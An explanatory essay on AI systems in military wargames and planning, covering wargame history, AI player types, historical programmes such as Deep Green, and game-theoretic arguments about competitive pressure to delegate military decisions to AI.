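# AI decision-makers in military wargames and the pressure to adopt them

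## What a wargame is and how AI takes part in it

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which opposing players make decisions and a set of rules or an umpire determines the results. Armed forces use wargames to train officers and test plans without risking lives. Artificial intelligence (AI) now fills several roles in wargames, from drafting the scenario to commanding one of the sides, and militaries are starting to use related software to plan real operations. If such a system made clearly better decisions than trained officers, a government would have to choose how much decision-making to hand over to it, knowing that its rivals faced the same choice.

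The modern wargame comes from Prussia, where Leopold von Reisswitz built a table-top game with model terrain in 1811. His son helped develop it, and the chief of the Prussian General Staff recommended it to the whole army in 1824. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) lists three uses today: education and training, planning, and informing the decisions of senior leaders. The Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit used wargames for more than one of these purposes from 1942 to 1945. It played out attacks on convoys, with the escort commanders viewing the board through a screen that hid the submarines' tracks. The games suggested, correctly, that German submarines were slipping in among the merchant ships instead of firing from outside the convoy. The unit also ran courses for officers about to go on escort duty.

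A game can also expose a bad plan. In 1905 Major General Grierson ran a five-month game of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to carry the British Army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game, only 22 vessels were running by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days.

### How a turn works

*Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* (Turnitsa, 2016) describes the basic cycle of a wargame. The game presents a situation. The player studies it, picks a future state to aim for and chooses a course of action, meaning one candidate plan for the military problem. The game's method then weighs that plan against the opponent's, game time advances, and the players face the situation their plans have produced.

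The weighing is called adjudication: deciding what happens as a result of the players' moves. The UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes four ways of doing it:

- free, where expert umpires rule on their professional judgement;
- rigid, where fixed rules, data and procedures (often with dice) give the result;
- semi-rigid, where an umpire may modify or overrule what the rules give;
- consensual, where players and umpires agree on the likely outcome.

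Military staffs use a cut-down form of wargame, called the course of action wargame, to test a plan step by step against the enemy's probable responses before the commander adopts it. It is probably the most common kind of wargame in British defence. The German armed forces' *Wargaming Handbook* warns that headquarters often pick the plan first and then play the game to justify it.

Military writers sort decisions into three levels, though they disagree about where the lines fall. Tactical decisions concern how to fight an engagement, such as which side of a hill a platoon should attack. German infantry leaders practise these on a sand table with miniature troops. Operational decisions arrange forces across a campaign. In 2014 and 2015, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran operational games with the US military to see how long NATO's troops in the Baltic states could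 hold off a Russian invasion. They held out for a few days in the games, and NATO then reinforced the region. Strategic decisions settle what a war is for, what risks are worth taking and when to escalate or stop. When Germany's defence ministry set up strategic games in 1927, it included diplomats, industrialists, journalists and civil servants alongside the officers because it believed that a purely military view had lost Germany the First World War.

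### From umpire's assistant to commander

An AI system can take almost any role in a wargame. It can serve as an umpire who estimates the result of a move, an analyst who sorts the hundreds of pages of notes from a large game, or an adviser who drafts or criticises plans for a human player. It can also play the opposing force or command a side outright.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, welcome most of the supporting roles. They want language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can reason and choose actions in words) to write scenarios, answer players' requests for information and suggest how an adversary might respond. But they call it a category error to treat a game played only by models as wargaming, because a wargame exists to study human judgement under pressure, and a game between models produces data about models.

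Official definitions of a wargame mostly require human decisions. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* includes this requirement and classes fully automated play as simulation-assisted analysis. The Bundeswehr's handbook is stricter and excludes even games between a person and a computer opponent. An older American definition from 2006, reproduced by the Naval Postgraduate School, requires only a simulation "by whatever means" of two or more opposing forces. AI researchers generally use the word in that wider sense. Their experiments without human players can show how a machine commander behaves, which is useful to know if someone intends to appoint one, but they cannot show how a crisis between people would unfold.

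Two of the roles, adviser and commander, are easy to run together. An invented turn separates them.

Blue and Red dispute an island where Blue keeps forty soldiers. On turn three, the umpire tells Blue's commander that six Red coastguard cutters have surrounded the ship bringing the soldiers' water, that the island has four days' supply left, and that a missile battery on Red's coast has switched on its radar.

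In decision support, AI provides information, ranks options or drafts them, and a person chooses. The system turns the report into three courses of action: hold off and open talks through a neutral state, send a frigate to escort the supply ship in, or jam the battery's radar and break through at night. It estimates each option's chance of success, forecasts Red's reply, and ranks the escort highest. But the commander remembers that Red's president has promised on television never to give way to a warship, which the ranking doesn't account for. She asks the system for a fourth option that uses an unarmed vessel, and orders it. The umpire rolls a die, the cutters let the vessel pass, and turn four begins a day later.

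Delegation means letting an AI system's choice take effect without a person making that choice themselves. The commander gives the system a goal (keep the garrison supplied) and a limit (do not fire first) beforehand. The same report comes in and the software produces the same ranking, but the order to escort now goes straight to the frigate without anyone weighing the president's promise. The commander reads about it later in the log. Giving her thirty seconds to veto the order would not make this decision support, because the order would still go out if she did nothing. The case is harder if she has to press a button marked "approve", and people disagree about how to classify it.

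The frigate's order also involves a larger decision than it appears to. In the delegated version, one movement order settles both the tactical question of how the ship gets past the cutters and the strategic question of whether forty soldiers on a rock are worth a confrontation with Red.

### Three kinds of AI player

The oldest kind of AI player is the scripted opponent. A designer writes rules such as "if outnumbered two to one, withdraw to the nearest town", and the program applies them. The program doesn't optimise anything itself, so it is only as good as the designer's idea of good play. It needs an expert to write the rules, and it depends on the expert having foreseen the situation. Human players soon learn its patterns.

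A game-playing system works out its own way of winning. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go in 2017, is the best-known example of learning by self-play combined with search.

1. The program reads the position into a neural network, a very large adjustable formula. The network gives each legal move a probability of being worth playing, and gives the position a value between −1 (certain loss) and +1 (certain win).
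2. The program searches ahead by trying out sequences of moves. At each step it follows the move *a* with the highest total of Q(*a*) + c · P(*a*) · √N / (1 + n(*a*)). Q(*a*) is the average result of that move so far, P(*a*) the network's probability for it, N the number of trials from this position, n(*a*) the number that began with *a*, and c a constant. The sum favours moves that have done well, plus promising moves that the search has hardly tried.
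3. After hundreds of trials it plays a move, usually the one it explored most. It then does the same for the other side, until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its values come closer to the actual result and its probabilities closer to the moves on which the search settled. The program then plays itself again, millions of times.

This method optimises only the expected final score. If the score counts taking a hill but not losing a battalion, the program will sacrifice the battalion to take the hill. The method also needs a score and rules that a computer can run very quickly. Rigid adjudication can supply these, but free adjudication cannot, because a panel of officers taking ten minutes per ruling would need about nineteen years without sleep to judge a million turns. Hidden forces add to the difficulty, because a commander lacks the complete view of the board that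 a chess program has. CNA (2020), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, concluded from that period that AI did superbly on well-defined tasks such as games, but became harder and riskier to apply as problems grew messier, with real operations among the messiest.

Military planners have nevertheless borrowed from these programs. The "E" in SCEPTER, a planning project of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), stands for "Engine", after chess engines. Its programme manager, Aaron Kofford, told the trade publication Breaking Defense that chess engines also help people by analysing their games and suggesting better moves, and that SCEPTER was "a tool for humans".

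The newest kind of player is a language model. The experimenter gives it a role ("you lead Blue"), a description of the crisis and a list of permitted actions, which might range from negotiation to nuclear attack. The model writes out some reasoning and chooses an action. A program or an umpire then works out the consequences and adds them to the text for the model's next turn. Some designs split each turn into stages. In experiments by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, which Panda and Reddie discuss, each model had to reflect on the situation and then forecast before acting.

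A language model needs no practice at the particular game and no numerical score, so it can play in the open-ended, expert-umpired games that a self-play program cannot handle. But nobody has trained it to win them. Its developers trained it first to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and then to give answers that human raters or automatic checks scored highly. Its choice for Blue is a by-product of that training, and may reflect whatever the training text happened to contain about crises. It can also propose something impossible, such as moving a ship that sank two turns ago. Designers can combine the methods, for instance by having a language model suggest five plans and a search program test each in a simulation.

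### What "better" could mean

A claim that an AI system beats human officers can rest on quite different measurements:

- it wins more games against the same opponents;
- it produces fewer invalid plans, meaning plans that break the rules or order units to do what they cannot do;
- it reaches a usable plan sooner;
- experienced officers give its plans higher marks, ideally without knowing which ones a machine wrote;
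- a country that followed its advice in a real war would come out better.

A game can measure wins, invalid plans, speed and ratings, but not the outcome of a real war, which is what a government cares about. AI can also help on one measure without helping on another, so whether it counts as an improvement depends on the measure chosen. DARPA's Squad X programme tested new equipment for infantry squads. *AI and Attack Radios Teach DARPA Unexpected Lessons*, published by AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, reports that AI gave its users an advantage in planning but did not necessarily speed up their decisions.

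Mouat (2025), who heads the UK Defence Academy's wargaming school, cautions players against deciding that a game is good because they won it. The British handbook adds that a single game can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable. A thousand victories are stronger evidence, but only about the world that the game's rules describe.

### Deep Green

The hope of giving commanders a chess-like machine is older than today's AI. In July 2007, DARPA invited proposals for a system that would let commanders think ahead and notice when a plan was going wrong, according to Washington Technology's *DARPA seeks industry ideas for 'Deep Green'* (2007). Colonel John Surdu, who ran the programme, had served in a brigade headquarters where events kept making plans obsolete before anyone could carry them out.

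Deep Green had three main parts. With the Commander's Associate, an officer would sketch a plan on a screen and explain it aloud, and the software would turn it into a course of action. Blitzkrieg would take the options for all sides and generate many possible futures. For example, if two forces met, one might collapse, one might slip away, or both might withdraw badly damaged. Crystal Ball would then compare those futures with reports from the real operation, update their likelihoods and warn the staff when a bad future was becoming more probable.

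In Deep Green, officers would write the options and make the decisions, while the machine worked out where each option might lead. Surdu observed that in much other research at the time, computers generated the options and people chose among them. Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA’s Commander’s Aid* quotes the solicitation's reason for having officers write the options: "Leaders from the field generally do not want machine-generated courses of action." DARPA still planned to fund some machine-generated options, beginning with variations on the officers' own ideas, and in the long run it wanted both people and machines to supply them.

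AFCEA's *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead* gives ambitious targets. The first phase was meant to analyse and present three options for each side in under 30 minutes, and the third phase was meant to do so in three minutes. The University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute had a $5.9 million share of the work, according to USC Viterbi's *Beyond Chess* (2008). These figures describe intentions and are not evidence that the predictions were any good. Surdu's own test was whether a commander and staff did better with the system than without it. Defense Industry Daily doubted that the system would pass easily, since nearly every earlier system of the type had ended up as a crutch or a distraction.

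### The positions and the disputed questions

Language models have since made it easy to generate the options that Deep Green left to officers, and the debate is now about who should choose among them. There are four main positions. The first is that a military must adopt a better AI decision-maker or fall behind. The second is that commanders should decide, with AI as an adviser. The third is that competitive pressure, the incentive to adopt a system because a rival has it or may get it, makes delegation dangerous. The fourth is that nobody can hand strategic judgement to a machine, and that talk of a race is overstated. People who hold these positions disagree on five questions: whether AI systems already plan and play better than people; whether skill in a simulated war carries over to a real one; whether AI decision-makers escalate more than people; whether a human who must approve an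 AI's choice is still making the decision; and whether states are under pressure to adopt these systems, and whether the limits they set hold.

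## The argument that a military must adopt a better AI decision-maker or fall behind

Supporters of adoption begin with the limits of human commanders. By the third night of an operation, an officer is tired and has forgotten some of the day's reports. They argue that a machine can work without tiring, keep track of every report and compare thousands of plans in the time an officer takes to read one. If its choices are also better, a government that refuses to use it will lose soldiers it could have saved, and may lose the war to a rival willing to use one.

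Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College defend this position at length. Their article *Beyond Belief* (2024), the last of three for the college's online journal War Room, discusses "empowered military AI", meaning systems that make lethal decisions independently. Hill and Gerras want the United States to lead in building such systems, although the prospect frightens them.

### What a machine commander would offer

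The most familiar advantage is speed. Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, gave examples in a December 2015 speech, *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*. Ukrainian commanders had told the Americans that concentrated artillery fire hit them within minutes after they transmitted by radio. In electronic warfare, American pilots who met an unfamiliar signal used to bring the details home, where specialists might later produce a countermeasure. DARPA had projects to build machines that would devise one during the flight. A staff that needs an hour to agree on a response is too slow to help much in either situation.

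Machines can also share what they learn. Work described a plan in which seven missiles fly at a group of warships. One flies high, watches the defences and reports anything new over a network. Software works out what to change, and a human commander adjusts all seven missiles in the next salvo. Work admitted that many people in his own department doubted that anyone could perfect or protect such a network.

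Another argument for AI is that human commanders can attend to only so many things at once. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, discussed this limit in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025. Nobody can give direct orders to 10,000 soldiers, so armies divide them into companies, platoons and squads, each with its own leader. Software might coordinate 10,000 drones without those layers. Scharre was explaining the appeal of such a system rather than recommending it, since he wants people to stay in control of war.

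Robert Work hoped AI would bring better judgement as well as quicker reactions. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz used the term *coup d'oeil* for a great commander's intuitive grasp of a battle, which he thought was inborn. Work predicted that learning machines would give it to "more and more commanders", though he expected uncertainty to remain (Breaking Defense, 2017).

The case for adoption can also be made on humanitarian grounds. Scharre reports in *Army of None* that some people argue autonomous weapons could make war more humane, because machines never get angry or seek revenge, and because autopilots have already made airliners much safer. If an average of 100 soldiers would die under officers' plans for an operation and 80 would die under a machine's plans, anyone who insists on using the officers' plans has to justify the 20 additional deaths.

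Most of these examples are tactical, but supporters also apply the argument to strategic decisions that leave leaders very little time. In a discussion published by Lawfare, a speaker summarised the view of people who want more AI in nuclear decision-making. They think AI could identify threats faster than people can and list courses of action for a president facing a nearly impossible choice. The president would still make the decision, so this is an argument for decision support. To justify delegating the decision to AI, supporters need to show that keeping a person in the loop makes the outcome worse.

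### Whether it is wrong and whether it would work

Before trying to show this, Hill and Gerras separate two objections that critics often combine. One is that a military should not give a machine lethal authority, and the other is that a machine could not use that authority well. Someone can accept the first and reject the second, but Hill and Gerras suspect that fear leads people to confuse them. They cite risk expert David Ropeik's list of thirteen "fear factors" and count eight that apply to advanced AI, including its novelty, its potential for catastrophe and people's lack of control over it.

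They then give three reasons to doubt that humans will stay at the centre of military decisions:

- Biology limits people. Officers tire, forget and become emotional, and the whole range of human intelligence may be narrow compared with what machines could reach.
- Future wars will move too fast for a human in the loop. Overwhelmed officers will take risky shortcuts that undermine the system they are supposed to supervise. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, put it bluntly: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose."
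- Rivals have their own motives. Russia and China have shrinking working-age populations and fear American technology, and an authoritarian government may prefer machines to soldiers who could one day turn against it.

The two objections are rightly separated, but a successful test would answer only the claim that the machine cannot do the job, not the moral objection. Hill and Gerras try to dismiss the moral objection too, arguing that moral concerns have a dismal record of stopping new weapons. Even if they did, that wouldn't make a weapon right to use. The record is also more mixed than Hill and Gerras suggest. Scharre points out that early twentieth-century attempts to ban submarines and aircraft failed, while the ban on chemical weapons has generally succeeded, although it did not stop Bashar al-Assad from using them.

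The prediction about performance also has less support than its confident tone implies. Human biology limits officers, but that doesn't show what limits a machine will have, and Kendall's remark is a forecast. Hill and Gerras call for hard tests in complex, uncertain simulated battles, in which a machine must "be better than the best." Yet they also want the United States to assume from the outset that AI will surpass human commanders. They would accept the opposite conclusion only after failures lasting probably decades and costing at least hundreds of billions of dollars, so a failed test would mostly be a reason to fund another.

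### Work's question

According to *Army of None*, Robert Work asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" and these machines made decisions faster, even if the decisions were bad. General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called this problem the Terminator Conundrum.

A military might adopt a machine it considers worse than its own officers, because waiting for the officers to decide would do more harm than the machine's mistakes. Scharre adds that a military might build autonomous weapons simply because it fears that others will.

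Work's 2015 speech contains a partial answer to this argument. He believed strongly that only humans should decide to use lethal force, but he made an exception for defence against attacks at machine speed. Israel's Iron Dome system already calculated which incoming missiles would land on empty ground and did not fire at them. He expected cyber defence to need the same autonomy. But the rival controls how broad this exception is, because as its attacks become faster, more of a military's own decisions count as urgent defence.

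### The adoption game

A simple game shows when one side's decision should depend on its rival's. Blue and Red each decide whether to adopt an AI decision-maker, without knowing what the other has decided. In this example, with invented payoffs, each side gets 0 if neither adopts. If only one adopts, it gets 4 − *r*, where *r* is its loss from accidents its own system causes, and the other side gets −6. If both adopt, neither has an advantage and each gets −*R*, where *R* is each side's loss from accidents when both systems are in use. *R* may well be higher than *r*, since two fast systems can trigger each other.

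| Accident costs | If the rival holds back | If the rival adopts | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1, *R* = 3 | adopt 3, hold back 0 | adopt −3, hold back −6 | adopt, whatever the rival does |
| *r* = 5, *R* = 5 | adopt −1, hold back 0 | adopt −5, hold back −6 | do what the rival does |
| *r* = 5, *R* = 7 | adopt −1, hold back 0 | adopt −7, hold back −6 | hold back, whatever the rival does |

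When accidents do little damage (*r* = 1, *R* = 3), both sides adopt and end up with −3, although mutual restraint would have given them 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Blue does better by adopting even if it is certain that Red will hold back, so trusting Red doesn't solve the problem. Only an agreement that each side can check, with a penalty for breaking it, would change the choice.

When both costs are 5, each side does better by adopting only if the other is likely to adopt too. If Blue thinks that Red will adopt with probability *p*, Blue's expected payoff is −1 − 4*p* from adopting and −6*p* from holding back, so adopting is better once *p* exceeds one half. Two governments that both prefer mutual restraint can end up with −5 each if each thinks the other is slightly more likely than not to adopt.

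With *r* = 5 and *R* = 7, the machine is so dangerous that Blue does better to stay behind than to adopt it too. Hill and Gerras write that "simple game theory" suggests Russia and China will feel compelled to develop empowered military AI. That follows only if accidents would do little enough harm, which Hill and Gerras do not estimate, and with the values in the last row the same reasoning leads to restraint.

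A change in reliability is the most obvious thing that can move a real case from one row to another. Better testing might cut *r* from 5 to 1 and *R* from 7 to 3, which turns the last row into the first. Both sides would then adopt and get −3, instead of holding back and getting 0. The safer machines would leave both countries worse off because accidents would no longer be bad enough to deter them from adopting.

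A government can also be wrong about the costs. If both sides believe the costs in the first row apply when those in the last row do, both adopt the AI and each incurs a cost of 7, the worst result in the table. Scharre told Rodriguez that countries might become overconfident in this way, and compared them with Tesla drivers who died after trusting the car's autopilot too much.

Secrecy matters most when each side wants to match the other. Outsiders can count tanks and aircraft, but, as Scharre observes, they can hardly tell whose swarming algorithm is better without fighting. Governments deliberately make the comparison harder. Work promised to "reveal to deter and conceal for warfighting advantage", and wanted competitors to wonder what was being hidden. Those competitors may well guess too high. If Red's guess rises from 40 to 60 per cent, Red adopts, even though Blue has done nothing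 except keep quiet.

Overestimating a rival can also change the payoffs. Suppose *r* = 5 and *R* = 7, so that Blue ought to hold back, but Blue's analysts exaggerate Red's system and put the loss from being left behind at 10 instead of 6. Blue now prefers to adopt if it thinks Red is even slightly more than 25 per cent likely to do so. Public statements give analysts plenty to exaggerate. Work quoted the Russian chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, as saying that a fully robotic unit able to conduct operations independently might be possible in the near future. Work took this statement about a possibility as a sign that adversaries were considering the move. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, warns that perceiving a race may be enough to lead competitors to cut corners on testing, which would increase everyone's losses from accidents.

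Finally, the two sides may not have the same payoffs. Work hypothesized that authoritarian governments see people as the weak link and will drift towards full automation, as Soviet planners had done. Hill and Gerras add fear of a coup as a motive. If Red's ruler gets a bonus of 3 for needing fewer officers, and both accident costs are 5, Red adopts the AI regardless of what Blue does. Blue would have preferred mutual restraint, but its best response is to adopt the AI too.

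### A race with adjustable safety

In the adoption game, a government can only adopt or decline, but a real government can also get its system sooner by testing less. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

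In the version where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, a team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and there the reduction adds a risk ε of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. Teams keep reducing safety until the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, they stay at full safety.

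With μ = 1 and two teams at maximum enmity, each team chooses *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five such teams, the chance rises to 80 per cent. In the two-team case, halving the enmity reduces it to zero.

Armstrong and colleagues were also surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. If each of the two hostile teams learns its own capability, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds, because a team that knows it is weak takes the risk of low safety. The chance is also two thirds if each team knows both capabilities, because a leader with a close rival can't be very cautious without losing its lead.

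This is compatible with the adoption game, where secrecy did harm, because a different fact is secret in each. In the model, every team is already racing and the secret is how strong the teams are, while in the adoption game it is whether the rival is racing at all. A government that is holding back gains from being able to prove it, but two governments already in a close race may behave worse once they know how close it is.

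The model fits military AI only in part. It assumes a single race with one winner and disasters that hurt every team equally, whereas a military adopts many systems over many years, can copy a rival's, and may suffer an accident that harms only its own troops. The model's percentages therefore can't be used to estimate real risks. Its mechanism applies better to militaries. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which each team lowers its precautions slightly in response to the others, so precautions can reach a dangerous level without any team choosing that level outright.

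### Adopting a machine because it will not back down

A government might also want a machine because no one can talk it out of a threat. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window has an advantage, because the other now has to swerve. The adoption game turns into chicken when accidents do little harm to a lone adopter but are ruinous if both sides adopt, for example with *r* = 1 and *R* = 7. Each side then wants to adopt first and make sure the other knows it.

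Schwartz and Horowitz, who circulated their research in 2025 as *Out of the Loop Again*, applied the idea to nuclear threats in *Delegating Destruction* (2026). A leader's threat of nuclear war against a nuclear-armed state is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably destroy the leader's own country. A computer would not stop for that reason unless someone programmed it to.

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system close to this, called Dead Hand. It used radiation, seismic and pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected an explosion and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an official in a protected bunker, who made the final decision. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needs its own version to deter attack. Schwartz and Horowitz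 asked whether an aggressor could use full automation to get its way.

They tested this on people in the United Kingdom with a story set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops there. In one version, Putin keeps control of the launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence confirm that this system is on.

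The first study, in September 2023, assigned 800 members of the public to one version or the other. Those who read about the automated system put the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line 12.3 percentage points higher than the others did, and the chance of an accidental launch about 13 points higher. Twenty per cent of them strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of the others. But they were not significantly more supportive of raising military spending or keeping Britain's nuclear weapons.

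The second study, with about 1,060 people in February 2024, dropped the sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Participants still found the threat more believable when it was automated, but the difference in willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024, 117 Members of Parliament read both versions. Their support for crossing the line was about nine points lower when the threat was automated. Yet they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 per cent either way, and did not think accidents significantly more likely with automation. Automation therefore made the MPs more inclined to back down without making the threat more believable to them, as the theory had predicted it would. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, or may have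 thought giving way would be easier to explain to voters.

These results are some evidence that the motive exists, but only weak evidence that such a system would work in a crisis. The respondents read in the story that the system was on, whereas a real government would have to judge whether Putin was bluffing about it. Schwartz and Horowitz stress that their findings are no reason to build such a system.

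The commitment motive also gives states a reason to adopt AI even if it doesn't decide better than people. The machine makes threats believable because it ignores a consideration that any sane leader would weigh. Enemies must know about such a system for it to work, whereas a military may want to hide a planning system from them.

### Pressure inside one military

Officers may come to rely on a machine even if no rival has one. If a brigade staff plays ten exercises against planning software and loses nine, the general who reads the results may well ask why the staff isn't using the software. The exercises may have left out allies, politics and civilians, but the score is easy to report and doesn't measure what was left out.

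Fear of blame can also push a commander to follow the machine. Suppose she thinks her own plan has a 70 per cent chance of success and the machine's plan 60 per cent. If her plan fails, an inquiry will find the rejected recommendation in the log, and she can expect a penalty of, say, 10. If the machine's plan fails, the penalty is 5 because she followed the approved procedure. Her expected penalty is 3 for her own plan and 2 for the machine's, so she protects her career by choosing the plan she thinks worse. One participant in a discussion on a U.S. Air Force website, who co-wrote the essay *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, imagined AI systems giving teams of people "advice that has the moral force of orders". The penalties in this example already give the machine's advice a similar force.

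Budgets make the change hard to reverse. A defence ministry may pay for planning software by cutting planning staff, which removes the posts where captains would have learned to plan. Ten years later, the software would be better than the available officers, partly because fewer of them would be good planners. A shrinking supply of recruits, which Hill and Gerras see as a motive for Russia and China, would add to the temptation to replace staff with software.

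Companies that sell the systems also have a commercial interest in the argument. Work later became chairman of SparkCognition Government Systems and a director of Raytheon Technologies, according to his author page at Defense One, which published an article he co-wrote on why the Pentagon needed AI more than ever. This doesn't make his question a bad one, but a government needs people who don't sell the systems to advise it on how large the threat is.

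Armed forces resist new methods too. Scharre recalls that cavalry officers were unenthusiastic about tanks, and says that senior American officers still generally want humans in the loop, even though official US policy doesn't require it. This may slow adoption for decades. It is less effective against small changes, and the garrison on the disputed island shows how these can add up:

1. In the first year, the software ranks the plans that Blue's staff have written.
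2. The staff get busy, and the software starts to write the plans as well.
3. Red begins to react within minutes, so headquarters cuts the time for approving a plan from an hour to two minutes.
4. Commanders approve nearly every resupply plan unchanged. Headquarters lets those orders go out automatically, and commanders keep a veto.
5. One of the automatic orders sends a frigate through Red's cutters.

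Each step towards delegating decisions to an AI has a sensible reason, and a middle-ranking officer could authorise it, so no minister ever has to decide whether to delegate.

### Whether faster means winning

One objection to the argument is that quick decisions don't win wars by themselves. Work acknowledged this in an interview with Joint Force Quarterly (2017), explaining that the aim was to achieve effects on the battlefield faster and that faster decisions were only part of it. If Blue's staff take two hours to decide and the frigate takes ten hours to arrive, a machine that decides in one second saves only a sixth of the total time. But if a missile will hit in ninety seconds, the same machine leaves nearly all of that time to respond.

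Speed can also multiply mistakes. For example, a machine that fires every interceptor at decoys in the first minute would lose the battle sooner than a slower human officer would.

Supporters reasonably reply that in some kinds of fighting, faster decisions can beat better ones. If Blue can act three times before Red responds once, Red is always responding to a situation that no longer exists, and its careful plan may do worse than Blue's mediocre ones. According to CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), Chinese military academics have speculated about a "battlefield singularity", in which combat becomes too fast for human decisions. The argument is strongest where decisions are frequent and each can correct the last, as in jamming radars or steering drones.

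The argument works badly for irreversible decisions. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, hesitated, checked with the radar operators and reported a malfunction. The satellites had in fact mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. A quicker decision based on the warning alone could have started a nuclear war.

The loss from adopting late may also be smaller than the −6 in the game. Work expected "a lot of fast followers", because the technology comes from commercial firms and will be available to everyone, and he told his audience not to count on a lasting advantage. Scharre thinks that finding the best way to use a new technology matters more than getting it first. If a military that adopts late can copy a rival's system within a year, it loses heavily only if war comes during that year. Hill and Gerras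 would answer that nobody knows when war will come.

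## The argument for AI as adviser and the commander as decider

Most armed forces say they want AI to advise and people to decide. The software should suggest plans a staff might miss, test them and play the enemy, and a commander who will answer for the result should choose. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* promises to keep "human judgment central to planning and adjudication". People who hold this position can agree with supporters of adoption that officers get tired and staffs are slow. They disagree only about whether a military has to hand the decision to AI to get the benefit.

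Those who want AI to advise and commanders to decide argue that people and machines are good at different things. *Snow Globe* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes wargames in which people played alongside or against language models, with the aim of getting results that neither could reach alone. On the disputed island, software can work out in seconds how long the garrison's water will last at each level of rationing, while the commander remembers what Red's president promised on television. Pairing them only helps if they make different mistakes, because a commander checking the machine's work can't correct errors that she also overlooks.

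Accountability is a separate reason to leave the decision to an officer, even one who chooses no better than the machine. A court can try an officer for ordering an unlawful attack, and voters can remove a minister who starts a foolish war, but nobody can punish a program. The people who built, bought and switched on the software could share the blame, but each could truthfully say that they never chose that attack. A named person who makes the choice can be held responsible for it, provided she has the time and information to choose differently.

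Finally, much of the time AI can save is in preparing options, before the commander decides. Suppose a staff needs ten hours to prepare options and the commander needs half an hour to pick one. If software cuts the preparation to one hour, the whole process takes an hour and a half. Delegating the choice as well would save only another half hour. This argument applies much better to planning than to air defence, where the choice itself has to be quick.

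### Testing plans

Thirty-two officers at the US Army Command and General Staff College used a language model on 12 November 2025 to test plans for a war in the Indo-Pacific. They had spent three days writing the plans themselves, in two groups of 16. For each turn, they entered every unit's task, purpose and grid square in a spreadsheet. The model had access to the scenario, military doctrine and tables of missile hit probabilities, and returned 800 to 1,200 words on losses, fuel stocks and new positions.

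The officers then took 60 to 90 seconds to check the result and repeatedly changed it. They made the enemy deadlier when the model underestimated how many missiles would arrive together, and they enforced a rule that supply units stayed put unless someone had ordered them to move. On the sixth turn, the model flagged that a staging base would run short of fuel, which the officers planning the supplies hadn't noticed. The arrangement works best in cases like this, where the model identifies a problem that people can verify and then solve in their own way.

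The figures for the exercise are less convincing. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, by staff and students of the college, claims that the officers got through five times as much as teams working by hand. The two groups using AI completed nine turns between them in under three hours, and the manual teams completed one or two each. The AI groups therefore averaged about two to four and a half times as many turns. The article also counts the nine turns as equivalent to 900, because the model recalculated each one 100 times with different random results. These repeated runs show how much luck affects a plan, but they don't test different plans.

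According to the same article, the officers who used AI identified 40 per cent more risks and possible turns of events, and senior observers thought their plans were as good as those of an experienced headquarters. The college has not published the counts behind the 40 per cent figure, and a longer list of risks is only better if the risks are real. The observers' praise would also be stronger evidence if they had marked the plans without knowing which teams had used AI.

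The US Air Force's WarMatrix works on a larger scale, connecting existing simulations and databases and using AI to speed up the analysis. The Air Force first used it at GE 26, a two-week wargame in Virginia that ended on 27 March 2026. The more than 150 participants included allied planners and Pacific Air Forces leaders. People played the sides and made the plans, while the software used physics-based models to help work out the results and kept a record of decisions and evidence. The Air Force reported that the system made adjudication repeatable and scenarios quicker to build, but its release contained no measurements of either.

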